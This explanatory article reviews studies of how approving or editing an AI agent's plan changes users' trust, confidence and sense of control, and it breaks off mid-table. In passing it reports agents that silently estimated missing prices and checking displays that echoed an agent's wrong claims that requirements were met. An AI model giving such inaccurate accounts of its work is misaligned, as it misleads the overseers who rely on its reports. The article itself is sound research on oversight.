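# How approving an AI agent's plan changes users' trust and sense of control

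## What can approving an agent's plan change in the user?

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a booking service. Many agents begin by writing a plan that lists their proposed steps in ordinary language. The user reads the plan and approves, changes or rejects it, and the agent starts work only after approval. Developers add this approval step to catch misunderstandings before they do much damage, and to keep people in charge of software that can spend their money and overwrite their files.

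Pausing for approval may also change the user. After reading and accepting a plan, a user may trust it more, feel surer that it is correct, or feel more in control of what the agent does next. These effects are welcome when the plan is sound, but when it is flawed, the user starts the task less worried about a mistake that is still there.

### Reading, editing and accepting a plan

Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research, is a good example. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the software component that will do it. If a user wants a spreadsheet of recent papers on computer-using AI, the system proposes that a web-browsing component find the papers and gather their details, and that a coding component then write the file. The user can edit the steps directly, comment in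 the chat box, ask for a new plan, or press "Accept Plan". After an edit or a comment, the system drafts a new version for the user to review. No step runs until the user accepts. Plan approval means this final acceptance, and co-editing means the changes the user makes before it, alone or with the agent.

After approving a plan, the user can still pause the agent and take over its browser. If the plan stops working, the system drafts another and requests approval again. Irreversible actions require separate approval. Uploading a file always triggers a request, while scrolling never does. For unclear cases, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed.

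Mozannar and colleagues hypothesize that planning together has four benefits. It should clarify vague requests. It should let users add what they know, for instance that the charger they want is officially sold only on Microsoft's own site, when the agent was about to look on Amazon. Some users may also plan better than the agent. Finally, users who have seen the plan should be able to watch the agent less closely while it works. Trusting the agent in this way is careless, though, if the user would have approved a bad plan just as readily.

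Commercial products have simpler versions. Gemini's Deep Research tool drafts a research plan and offers two buttons, "Edit plan" and "Start research", according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. Coding agents usually have a "plan mode", in which the agent can look around but not change anything. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes one such agent, OpenDev, which has only read-only tools while it plans. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can rewrite the plan in a text editor and then choose one of the responses described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. "Yes, and use auto mode" starts the work and has a second AI model review later actions. "Yes, manually approve edits" starts the work but leaves each edit for the user to approve. "No, keep planning" sends the agent back to planning with the user's comments. Approving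 a plan in Claude Code therefore also determines how much the agent may do without asking.

Users have to switch plan mode on, and some developers think it will fall out of use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. Nadeem (2026), in *Plan mode is dead*, argues that a model need not ask the user about decisions it can make reliably. Nadeem built a coding app around planning and found that early users had little interest in the long specifications it produced.

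Users who do see plans still often object to them, though. The developer site Hyrax reports, from Anthropic's usage data, that users approve 97% of permission prompts (requests to let the agent take a single action) but reject 39% of plans. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve the prompts by reflex, which may be right. But choosing "No, keep planning" to reject a plan is also how users ask for a small change, so some of those rejections are probably requests for edits. The rejection rate alone also doesn't show whether the rejected plans were the bad ones.

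### A return flight on the wrong day

Suppose a traveller in London asks an AI travel agent to get them to a conference in Amsterdam that runs from Tuesday to Thursday, and home on Thursday evening. The agent proposes six steps:

1. Search for early flights from London to Amsterdam on Tuesday.
2. Book the cheapest one that lands before 10 a.m.
3. Reserve a hotel near the conference for Tuesday and Wednesday nights.
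4. Book an evening flight from Amsterdam to London on Wednesday.
5. Add the flights and the hotel to the traveller's calendar.
6. Email the full itinerary to the traveller.

An agent's travel plan might schedule the return trip a day early in step 4. Each step looks reasonable by itself, and the only sign of the error within the plan is that step 3 pays for a hotel room on a night when the traveller will already be home. This example is invented, but it is close to those researchers use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its problem with an agent that picks museum tickets for the wrong day, and *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) includes a return trip between London and Amsterdam as one of six tasks given to participants.

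Five things can now change in or around the traveller, and ordinary speech tends to run them together.

Trust is the traveller's belief that the agent or its plan will produce a correct result. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is whether the traveller accepts, changes or rejects the agent's work. Overreliance is accepting work that is wrong. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, because time, workload, effort and people's confidence in their own abilities also affect what they do.

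A user can rely fully on a plan they only partly trust. For example, a traveller with a taxi waiting outside may press Accept on a plan they only half believe. People who approve things all day also slowly stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Hyrax reports a test in which people blocked roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop does not have to mean that they came to trust the commands more.

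Reliance can even grow while trust shrinks. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported this pattern in its survey of more than 49,000 developers. According to ADTmag (2026), 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, yet 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it. The parallel with approving plans is rough, because adopting a tool is a looser form of reliance than accepting a particular answer from it.

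Confidence is how sure a user is of a judgment, whether they judge the plan to be right or wrong. When a traveller notices the word "Wednesday" and becomes certain that the plan is wrong, their confidence rises and their trust falls at the same time. Confidence can also rise without a change in accuracy, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found when they tested a new display of an agent's work. Confidence and trust are similar enough to measure with one question only when the user's judgment is "this plan is correct".

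Approving a plan can also change the traveller's sense of control, which is their feeling of determining what the agent does, and their actual control, which is the difference their choices make to what it does. Finding actual control means comparing what the agent does after one choice with what it would have done after another. If the traveller rewrites step 3 to ask for "a pleasant hotel near the conference", and the agent books the hotel it was going to book anyway, they may well feel that they shaped the trip, but they didn't change it. Changing "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in step 4 takes two seconds and hardly feels like steering, but it lets the traveller attend the last day of the conference. It may also leave them feeling more in charge and trusting the agent less.

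Claude Code's two ways of approving a plan also show that trust and a sense of control are distinct from actual control. Two developers can approve the same plan with equal trust in it and feel equally in charge when they do, even though one keeps a veto over every edit and the other gives it up.

### Trust that fits the plan

Whether more trust is good depends on what the user is trusting. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's abilities, and it leads people to rely on the automation when they shouldn't. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the automation's abilities. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and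 lost much of their potential benefit.

Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity, that matter a good deal for plans. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. It is poor when a large change in the machine's ability produces only a small change in people's trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than the whole system. In the Amsterdam plan, a user with highly specific trust would trust five steps but not step 4, while a single Accept button applies to all six.

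Many of Lee and See's examples are autopilots and industrial controllers, whose abilities change fairly slowly. An agent writes a new plan for each request, so the same agent can produce a sound plan for one request and a flawed one for the next. Even a user who knows the agent's average record would need to tell which plans are sound. For plan approval, calibrated trust therefore means high trust in sound plans and low trust in flawed ones.

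### Level and discrimination

In a hypothetical example, the travel agent produces ten plans, five sound and five flawed. Before an approval step is added, a user trusts four of the sound plans and three of the flawed ones. The level of trust is the share of all plans the user trusts, here 70%. Discrimination, which is close to what Lee and See call resolution, is the share of sound plans the user trusts minus the share of flawed plans the user trusts, here 80% minus 60%, or 20 percentage points. Two possible outcomes illustrate what adding an approval step could do.

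| | Sound plans trusted | Flawed plans trusted | Level | Discrimination | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 70% | 20 points | 6 of 10 |
| After calibration | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% | 80 points | 9 of 10 |
| After inflation | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0 points | 5 of 10 |

Trust is inflated when it rises even though neither the plan nor the user's judgment of it has improved. Psychologists have described several biases that would produce inflated trust, including the illusion of control (believing one has more influence than one does), the IKEA effect (valuing something more because one helped make it) and choice-supportive bias (judging an option more favorably because one chose it).

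In the table, the good outcome, calibration, lowers average trust from seven plans in ten to six. A company that surveyed its users and hoped to see trust rise would count calibration as a failure and inflation as a success. A researcher would need to test flawed plans to tell the two apart, since in both cases the number of sound plans the user trusts rises from four to five.

General wariness doesn't help much either. If the approval step made the user so suspicious that they trusted only two sound plans and one flawed one, the level of trust would drop to 30%, but discrimination would stay at 20 points and the user would still be right six times in ten. Their mistakes would now mostly be distrusting sound plans instead of trusting flawed ones.

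The share of plans that are flawed also matters. If nine plans in ten are sound, a user who trusts every plan is right 90% of the time without telling sound plans from flawed ones. As agents improve, this blind trust scores higher on a plain count of correct judgments, even though the user is no more likely to catch a flawed plan. It is therefore worth reporting trust in sound plans and trust in flawed plans separately.

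### Why approvers are surer to begin with

The easiest evidence to collect compares people who approved a plan with everyone else. Approvers will nearly always be more confident, even if approving had no effect on them.

Users who approve a plan can be more confident in it than other users even if approving it changed nobody's mind, because confident users are more likely to approve. This is a selection effect. Suppose 100 users read the same plan. Sixty are 80% sure that it is correct and approve it, while the other forty are 40% sure and reject it. Average confidence is 80% among approvers and (60 × 80 + 40 × 40) / 100, or 64%, across all 100 users. Approvers are therefore 16 points more confident than users in general and 40 points more confident than rejecters, but both gaps existed before anyone approved the plan. The 40% rejection rate in this example is plausible, since Claude Code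 users reportedly reject 39% of plans.

Lee and See review evidence that some people are readier to trust than others, and that this affects both how much they trust at first and how they interpret what they see next. People who trust more readily may not be more careless. In an experiment Lee and See cite, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for the others. So people who choose to approve plans may differ from everyone else in how well they judge plans as well as in how much they trust them, and it's hard to guess in which direction.

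When people see different plans and can tell good ones from bad even slightly, the plans they approve are better on average than the ones they reject. Some of the approvers' higher confidence is therefore justified by the plans themselves.

### What would show a change

To find out whether approving a plan affects users, a researcher has to randomly assign who gets to approve. In the simplest design, everyone reads the same mix of sound and flawed plans and rates how likely each is to give the right result. The researcher then randomly assigns each person to one of three groups. The first group decides whether to accept each plan, the second can edit it before deciding, and the third only reads it and learns that the agent will go ahead regardless. Everyone rates the plans again before the agent acts, because seeing an outcome, such as a booking for the wrong day, would obscure any effect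 of approving.

The study includes a group that only reads the plans because reading a plan twice, or being asked about it twice, can change a person's rating without any approval. If this group's confidence rises from 64% to 66% and the approval group's rises from 64% to 73%, having the decision accounts for about seven of the approval group's nine points. Separating the ratings by plan quality would show whether the seven-point gain came only from sound plans or from all of them. Participants should also rate their sense of control in both rounds, and researchers should record how each person's choices changed the agent's actions, because people can feel more in control without having more influence over the agent.

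People in the approval group must be free to reject the plan, or their approval isn't real, but those who approve it have then selected themselves again. The researcher therefore has to average over everyone who had the choice, including those who rejected the plan. Counting only the 60 who accepted would reintroduce the spurious 16 points.

Editing is harder to study because it changes the plan. A traveller who moves the return flight to Thursday ought to trust the new plan more than the old one. Researchers therefore need an independent person to grade the plan before and after the edits or, better, they can show the edited plan to someone who didn't edit it and compare that person's trust rating with the editor's. If the editor trusts the plan more, that is a sign of inflated trust, though the editor may also know something about the trip that the other person doesn't.

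Asking for a first rating can make people read more critically than they would at home, so a study should include a few participants who give only the second rating. Gaole He and colleagues used part of this design in an experiment where 248 people worked with an agent's plans and only some could edit them.

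## Does taking part in planning make trust more accurate?

He et al. predicted that participants who could edit an agent's plans would trust the right ones more often than participants who could only read them. They reasoned that editing a plan is a bit like debugging a program, and that looking for faults should make people more critical. The results did not support the prediction, and both groups were poor at telling sound plans from flawed ones.

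### Six errands, three of them badly planned

He and colleagues recruited 347 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and analyzed the answers of 248. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check, along with four people who ended up with more than three low-quality plans. Only editors could have ended up with that many, so excluding those four will have made the editors' results look slightly better.

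Of the 248 participants, 127 could only read the agent's plans, while 121 could also rewrite, add, delete and split steps. About half of each group then let the agent carry out the plan alone. The others supervised it and could approve, correct or replace each action.

All participants worked through the same six tasks in random order: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking a return flight to Amsterdam, and planning a week in Japan. The agent worked in a simulation, so no real money moved. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model that was already dated in 2025.

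The plans for the alarms, the flight and the trip to Japan were sound, and the other three had flaws. Most of these flaws arose because the agent turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action. The currency plan put buying euros and selling dollars under a single main step, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The credit card plan had no step for looking up the full card number, though the user had given only the last five digits. The repair plan ended with an extra step to notify the user, which matched none of the agent's tools. An attentive editor could have fixed the three plans by splitting the currency step, adding a card number lookup and deleting the notification step.

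For each plan, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted that carrying it out could give a correct outcome. He and colleagues graded the plans from 1 to 5, with a 5 for plans that covered everything the task required and gave all the necessary details. Participants could earn five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, which is a weak incentive to read the plans carefully.

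### What a score of 0.50 means

An answer scored 1 for calibrated trust if the participant trusted a plan with a grade of 5, or distrusted a plan with any lower grade. Otherwise it scored 0. Suppose that a group trusts a share *s* of the sound plans and a share *f* of the flawed ones. When half of the plans are flawed, the group's average score is

½*s* + ½(1 − *f*) = 0.50 + ½(*s* − *f*)

The difference *s* − *f* is the group's discrimination. A participant who trusts all six plans (*s* = *f* = 1) scores 0.50, as does one who distrusts all six. Tossing a coin also gives 0.50 on average, so a participant can raise the score only by telling the plans apart.

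The four groups averaged 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50.

| Task | Grade of the agent's plan | Readers, agent alone | Readers, supervising | Editors, agent alone | Editors, supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Credit card | 3 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Television repair | 3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Alarms | 5 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Flight | 5 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
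| Trip to Japan | 5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An average of 0.50 could come from blind trust, blind distrust or guessing, but the scores for single tasks show that it was almost certainly blind trust. On the television repair, scores of 0.03 to 0.10 mean that nearly everyone trusted a flawed plan. On the alarms, 94% and 97% of readers trusted a sound one. Across all the tasks, readers trusted about 87% of the sound plans and about the same share of the flawed ones.

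The riskiness of an errand could have helped participants spot the flawed plans. In a pilot study, people had rated the three errands with flawed plans as riskier than the other three. In the main study, participants who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less (a correlation of −0.29). *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students with a general-purpose agent, also reports that trust varied from task to task. Drafting emails was the only task where the students' wish to approve the agent's work clearly exceeded their trust in it. In He and colleagues' experiment, someone who simply distrusted risky errands would have distrusted some of the flawed plans, and so would have appeared to be good at judging plans. But the correlation between trust in a plan and the plan's quality was only 0.056.

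He and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.72 between plan quality and calibrated trust. They take this to mean that people calibrate their trust better when the plan is good, but the correlation would appear even if nobody exercised any judgment, because someone who trusts every plan scores 1 on every good plan and 0 on every bad one.

Participants said whether they expected a correct outcome, but the researchers scored their answers against the grade of the plan, and good plans didn't always lead to good outcomes. With nobody editing or supervising, the agent completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time despite a flawed plan, and the Japan trip only 6% of the time despite a sound one. A participant who doubted the Japan plan was therefore marked wrong, even though the agent usually failed at that task. Scoring by outcomes would not have made participants in that group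 look accurate, though. 81% of them trusted the Japan plan, and 89% trusted the currency plan, which never worked. About as many, 87%, trusted the flight plan, which worked 98% of the time.

People did somewhat better at judging what the agent had done. He and colleagues scored trust in the execution in the same way, by whether it matched the correctness of the result. In the group that neither edited the plan nor supervised the agent, 54% of the results were correct, so trusting every result would have scored 0.54. The group scored 0.66. Supervising the agent didn't improve on this.

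### Judging a plan after changing it

For editors, 0.50 is only a rough benchmark, because they may have changed the plans they judged. An editor who fixes the currency plan by splitting its crowded step and then trusts it scores 1, while one who deletes something necessary from the alarm plan and then trusts it scores 0. The editors' scores reflect both how well they judged plans and how well they edited them.

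Some editors repaired the currency plan. Its average grade rose from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, and the agent's success rate rose from zero to between 10 and 13%. But others damaged plans that had nothing wrong with them. The average grade of the alarm plan fell from 5.0 to 4.3 among editors who let the agent work alone, and to 4.8 among those who supervised it. Editors used the delete button most often, 394 times compared with 183 additions and 126 splits, which may be how some sound plans lost details they needed.

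The alarm task was also the only one where editing had a statistically significant effect on calibrated trust, which it lowered. Some editors broke the plan and went on trusting it, and this alone would have lowered their score. Others may have grown suspicious of a good plan. The published averages don't separate these two effects.

The paper's counts allow a rough correction to the benchmark. He and colleagues report 717 plans with the top grade across the experiment. The 127 readers account for 381 of these, since each saw three sound plans and couldn't alter them. That leaves 336 among the editors' 726 plans, or 46%, compared with 50% before editing. An editor who trusted every plan would have scored about 0.46 on average, and one who distrusted every plan about 0.54. The editors' actual score was 0.50, halfway between the two. They may have done slightly better than blind trust, but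 the gain is small given that they could rewrite every plan.

The experiment probably did not miss a large benefit. Average scores varied little from person to person (the standard deviation was 0.13), so with about 120 people in each group, a true difference of more than about four points between editors and readers is unlikely. However, this comparison measures the effect of being allowed to edit, and 17 of the 121 editors never changed anything. Editing might do more for people who use it, but comparing only those people with the readers would bring back the selection effect.

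### Lower confidence and more work

The questionnaire results give no sign that editing the plan inflated trust. After all six tasks, participants filled in a standard questionnaire about trust in automation, and their average answer on the general trust scale was 3.5 out of 5. He and colleagues found no significant effect of editing or supervising on any of the four trust scales they tested.

Editing did make the work harder, affecting mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and taking part in either stage added to participants' load. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with a newer model, GPT-5.1, which planned kitchen tasks for a pair of robot arms. Each of their 35 participants used three versions of the system: one that hid the robot's plan, one that displayed a simple plan, and one with a detailed plan that they could edit. They rated the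 workload at 37.9 with the editable plan and 29.9 with the simple one, but the robot did not succeed significantly more often with the editable plan. The study didn't measure trust.

In a study by He and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in the planning for each task on a five-point scale. Surprisingly, people who neither edited nor supervised were the most confident, significantly more so than both groups of editors.

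This result counts against the simple claim that taking part in planning makes people surer of the plan. If that were true, users who could edit the plan should have been more confident in it, but they were less confident. A selection effect can't easily explain the gap, since the researchers decided who could edit. Any tendency to favor one's own work was too weak here to outweigh whatever made the editors less sure.

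It may still have been present, though. An editor who spots a problem, tries to fix it and remains uneasy will report low confidence, but might have reported even lower confidence without the edit. To find out, He and colleagues would have needed a rating from before the editing began. This is not hard to collect. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), participants rated their trust in an AI-written plan before choosing where the planner should start refining it.

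The interface could also explain the lower confidence. Users had to edit numbered steps up to three levels deep and remember that each main step would become one action. One participant called the planning "really challenging". Someone who isn't sure whether they split a step correctly has lost confidence in their own editing, but may think as well of the agent as before. A rating of confidence "in planning" could reflect confidence in either the user's own editing or the agent.

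Lower confidence would be an improvement only if the editors had lost confidence mainly in the flawed plans, but He and colleagues report the drop across all tasks together. Over the whole experiment, confidence in the planning was only weakly correlated with plan quality (0.14).

The experiment tested co-editing rather than approval by itself. Readers went ahead with the agent's plan whether they liked it or not, and editors could change a plan but had no button to reject it. The experiment had no group that could only approve or reject a plan, which is the choice most users of a plan mode face.

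### Were the plans too plausible?

He and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the flawed plans because they looked right. All six had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. A participant who left most of the plans unchanged explained that "they looked fine".

This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't test it. Sound and flawed plans came in the same tidy, numbered format, so we can't tell whether people would have been more careful with a flawed plan that looked bad.

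The flaws may also have been very hard to see. "Buy euros, then sell dollars" is a good instruction for a human assistant, and it failed only because this agent carried out one action per main step. The tutorial covered this rule, but participants had to remember it and apply it to a plan that otherwise made sense. The unnecessary last step of the repair plan looks like simple courtesy. A return flight on the wrong day is a different sort of mistake, because travellers know when they want to come home and can check the plan against that. People may be much better at catching plans that get their wishes wrong than plans that get the software wrong, but He and colleagues' three flawed plans provide little evidence about how well people catch mistakes about their wishes.

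The participants also had no wishes of their own to compare the plans with, because they were checking errands that someone else had written, in a simulation, for a small bonus. People about to spend their own money might read more carefully, but busy users might read less carefully than participants who had set aside half an hour to look at plans.

The model's age matters less than one might expect, at least for the results on trust in plans, because everyone started from the same six plans and a researcher could show people those plans today. But users are now likely to meet flawed plans less often. People who are used to sound plans may be even worse at noticing a rare bad one, or they may notice it more easily because it stands out. He and colleagues used equal numbers of sound and flawed plans, so their study can't show which is true.

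### Later experiments

The study closest in size is about checking facts. For *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 online participants judged ten factual claims, first by themselves and then again after receiving an AI system's verdict, which was correct for seven of the ten. The system had split each claim into three smaller ones to check in turn, which is roughly a plan for checking it. Some participants saw only the verdict. Others also saw the steps and the system's answer to each. A third group worked through the steps themselves before seeing any of this. (A fourth, which also had to rate the usefulness of each document, was the least accurate of all.)

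| What participants did | Agreed with correct verdicts | Agreed with wrong verdicts | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the verdict | 86% | 66% | 71% |
| Saw the verdict and the steps | 86% | 76% | 67% |
| Worked through the steps, then saw both | 80% | 66% | 66% |

The fairest test of taking part compares people who worked through the steps with people who only saw them. Working through the steps made people agree less often with both wrong and correct verdicts, and their final accuracy was about the same, so most of the change was general wariness. Questionnaire measures of trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, as in He and colleagues' experiment. However, agreement with a verdict measures reliance rather than trust, and nobody in this study approved a plan for an agent to carry out.

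Two small studies with newer agents did find more trust. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers plan two features for a bookmarking app. Each developer planned one feature in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and the other in Waypoint, a tool that lets users comment on particular parts of a plan, reject the agent's assumptions and add checks that the finished code must pass. On five-point scales, the developers trusted Waypoint more than plan mode (3.81 against 3.25) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan by itself (3.88 against 3.38). But they didn't rate the Waypoint plans as significantly more correct, and they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan.

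Felder and colleagues found more trust without a better grasp of the plan, but their evidence doesn't show that the extra trust was misplaced. They planted no flaws, and all 32 finished features passed their tests, as did 16 versions that agents built without a plan, so the developers had little reason for distrust. The plans may also have been better in ways the tests didn't cover. With Waypoint, developers asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 times in plan mode, and most requests of all kinds made it into the plans. They also spent 18 minutes on review and revision, compared with 8 in plan mode. The study compares two ways of taking part in planning, since developers reviewed and accepted a plan in both cases, and it had no group that stayed out of the planning.

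*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) compared two agents in a study of 16 people. One changed the spreadsheet all at once, and the other, called PISTA, worked in steps that users could inspect, question and edit. Participants completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% without it. In interviews, several said they trusted PISTA more, one of them "even though I was checking it manually", and another no longer felt the need to check so thoroughly. The paper presents this as a route to calibrated trust, but it doesn't report whether people trusted correct steps more than incorrect ones. PISTA's users gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done, so they may have had better grounds for their trust, but checking less thoroughly is still a concern when only about half of the subtasks are completed.

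Trust rose in these two studies but not in He and colleagues' much larger one. The two studies had better tools and newer agents, which may fully explain the difference. But the studies also differed in design. Each of He and colleagues' participants used one version of the agent and had nothing to compare it with, while the developers and the spreadsheet users tried both versions and could see that one had many more features. Some of what they reported as trust may have been a preference for the version with more features.

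People's trust in a newer agent can also fail to match the quality of their work with it on a realistic job. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure, and 11 of the 20 built a model that predicted this measure from the same information they had used to construct it. Such a model looks very accurate but is useless for predicting who will leave. Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. This is a correlation in a small group, and Ma and colleagues didn't vary who took part in planning.

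*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar gap among 36 people who oversaw agents' work. They detected defects much more often in some tasks than in others, but their confidence hardly changed.

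## Do people who miss a flaw become more confident?

To find out whether people who miss a flaw become more confident, a researcher has to measure their confidence both before and after they approve the plan. Suppose two travellers approve a plan with the return flight on the wrong day. One is 60% sure that the plan is right before pressing Accept and 75% sure a minute later. The other is 75% sure throughout. A researcher who asks only at the end will get the same answer from both, even though only the first traveller has grown more confident and gives any reason to think that approving had an effect.

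### A claim without a direct test

No published study seems to have measured people's stated confidence in a flawed plan both before and after they approved it, though a few come close in some respects.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* reports trust ratings from before and after people judged a plan. Its 30 participants judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. With the basic AI planner, half of whose plans were wrong, they rated their trust in the planner on a seven-point scale, accepted or rejected the plan, learned whether it was correct, and then rated their trust again. Average trust barely changed, going from 3.97 to 3.85. But because participants already knew whether the plan was correct when they gave the second rating, it is weak evidence of how deciding affected their trust.

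Another version of the planner let participants choose which of two steps it should start rewriting from. Their average trust was 4.12 before the rewrite and 4.45 after it, and they judged slightly fewer plans correctly than participants using the basic planner (1.38 out of 2, compared with 1.52). Neither difference was statistically significant, though both were in the direction one would expect if taking part inflated trust. Participants gave the second trust rating after the plan was rewritten, so it doesn't show how their view of the original plan changed.

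In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) let people revise their ratings of how ready an AI's work was, but people answered critical-thinking questions between the ratings. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who could edit the plans were less confident.

Approving a plan doesn't necessarily make people more confident in it, because people approve things they aren't convinced by. Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. In one of the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant noticed that the agent was getting its prices from an unofficial website but went along with it, saying, "I'm just gonna trust it."

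### Surer of the same mistakes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies using Microsoft's Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The last study produced the figure that comes closest to supporting the claim that people who miss a flaw become more confident.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, this was because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only half of the participants who got an estimated price noticed. In the second study, participants checked finished answers using different summaries of the agent's work. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

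For the third study, the researchers built a new interface for checking finished work. It kept the agent's full record of text and screenshots, and added a list of the task's requirements, a list of the assumptions the agent made, and links from each item to the evidence. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The researchers wrote these lists by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick.

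Each participant judged whether eight answers were correct, four with a copy of the ordinary interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. After each judgment, participants rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. The published averages are precise enough to work out how many judgments of each kind there were.

| Agent's answer | Participant's judgment | Number, ordinary interface | Number, new interface | Confidence, ordinary interface | Confidence, new interface |
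|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong (error found) | 13 | 13 | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Wrong | Correct (error missed) | 11 | 11 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Correct | Correct | 22 | 24 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Correct | Wrong (false alarm) | 2 | 0 | 1.50 | – |

When participants missed an error, they were more than a point more confident in their mistaken judgment with the new interface than with the ordinary one. They found the same number of errors with both interfaces, but found them faster with the new one, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface, but only because of two correct answers that participants had wrongly rejected with the ordinary one.

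Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' *g*, which puts results measured in seconds, percentages and rating points on one scale. It is the difference between two averages, divided by the typical spread of the individual scores, and then shrunk slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate the result. For confidence in missed errors, the averages differ by 4.82 − 3.64 = 1.18 points, the spread is about 1.34 points, and the correction for two sets of 11 ratings is about 0.96. So

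*g* = 0.96 × 1.18 / 1.34 ≈ 0.85

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The increase in confidence when people missed an error is therefore large. The reduction in the time people took to find errors is medium (−0.65), and the change in accuracy is negligible (0.18).

The effect of 0.85 is large but very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The calculation also treats the 22 ratings as coming from 22 different people, but only 12 took part, so some must have given more than one rating.

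If the effect is real, it also makes users' mistakes harder for them to catch. With the ordinary interface, participants were much more confident when they rightly accepted an answer (5.05) than when they wrongly accepted one (3.64), so rechecking the answers they felt least sure of would have caught some mistakes. With the new interface, their confidence was about the same in both cases (4.71 and 4.82), so it would have been little help in choosing which answers to recheck.

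The green ticks may explain why people who miss a flaw become more confident, as the researchers also suspect. A tick is quick to read and looks like the result of a check, even when it only repeats the agent's mistake.

None of this shows that approving a plan raises confidence, because the participants checked finished answers, not plans. The study compares confidence between one interface and another, so the higher figure shows how a different display may affect people's judgments. No one rated the same answer twice, so the study can't show how accepting an answer affects those judgments afterward.

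Other researchers have found that presentation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In Kaufman and Murali's *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 programmers judged short AI-written checks on what a piece of code should return. Some of the checks came with a comment in plain English. When the comment left out part of what the check required, the programmers were more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99, on a scale from 0 to 5), but they were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no comment. The difference in accuracy could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra confidence came from better judgment.

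Felder and colleagues found that developers felt more confident about the next steps after using Waypoint than after using an ordinary plan mode (4.31 versus 3.63 out of 5). But developers approved plans with both tools, so approval can't explain the difference.

### Confident whether or not they found the flaw

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of automatic tests in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but still passed the tests. Participants could submit only code that passed, but were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the final code met all the requirements.

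Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

| What the code had to do | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
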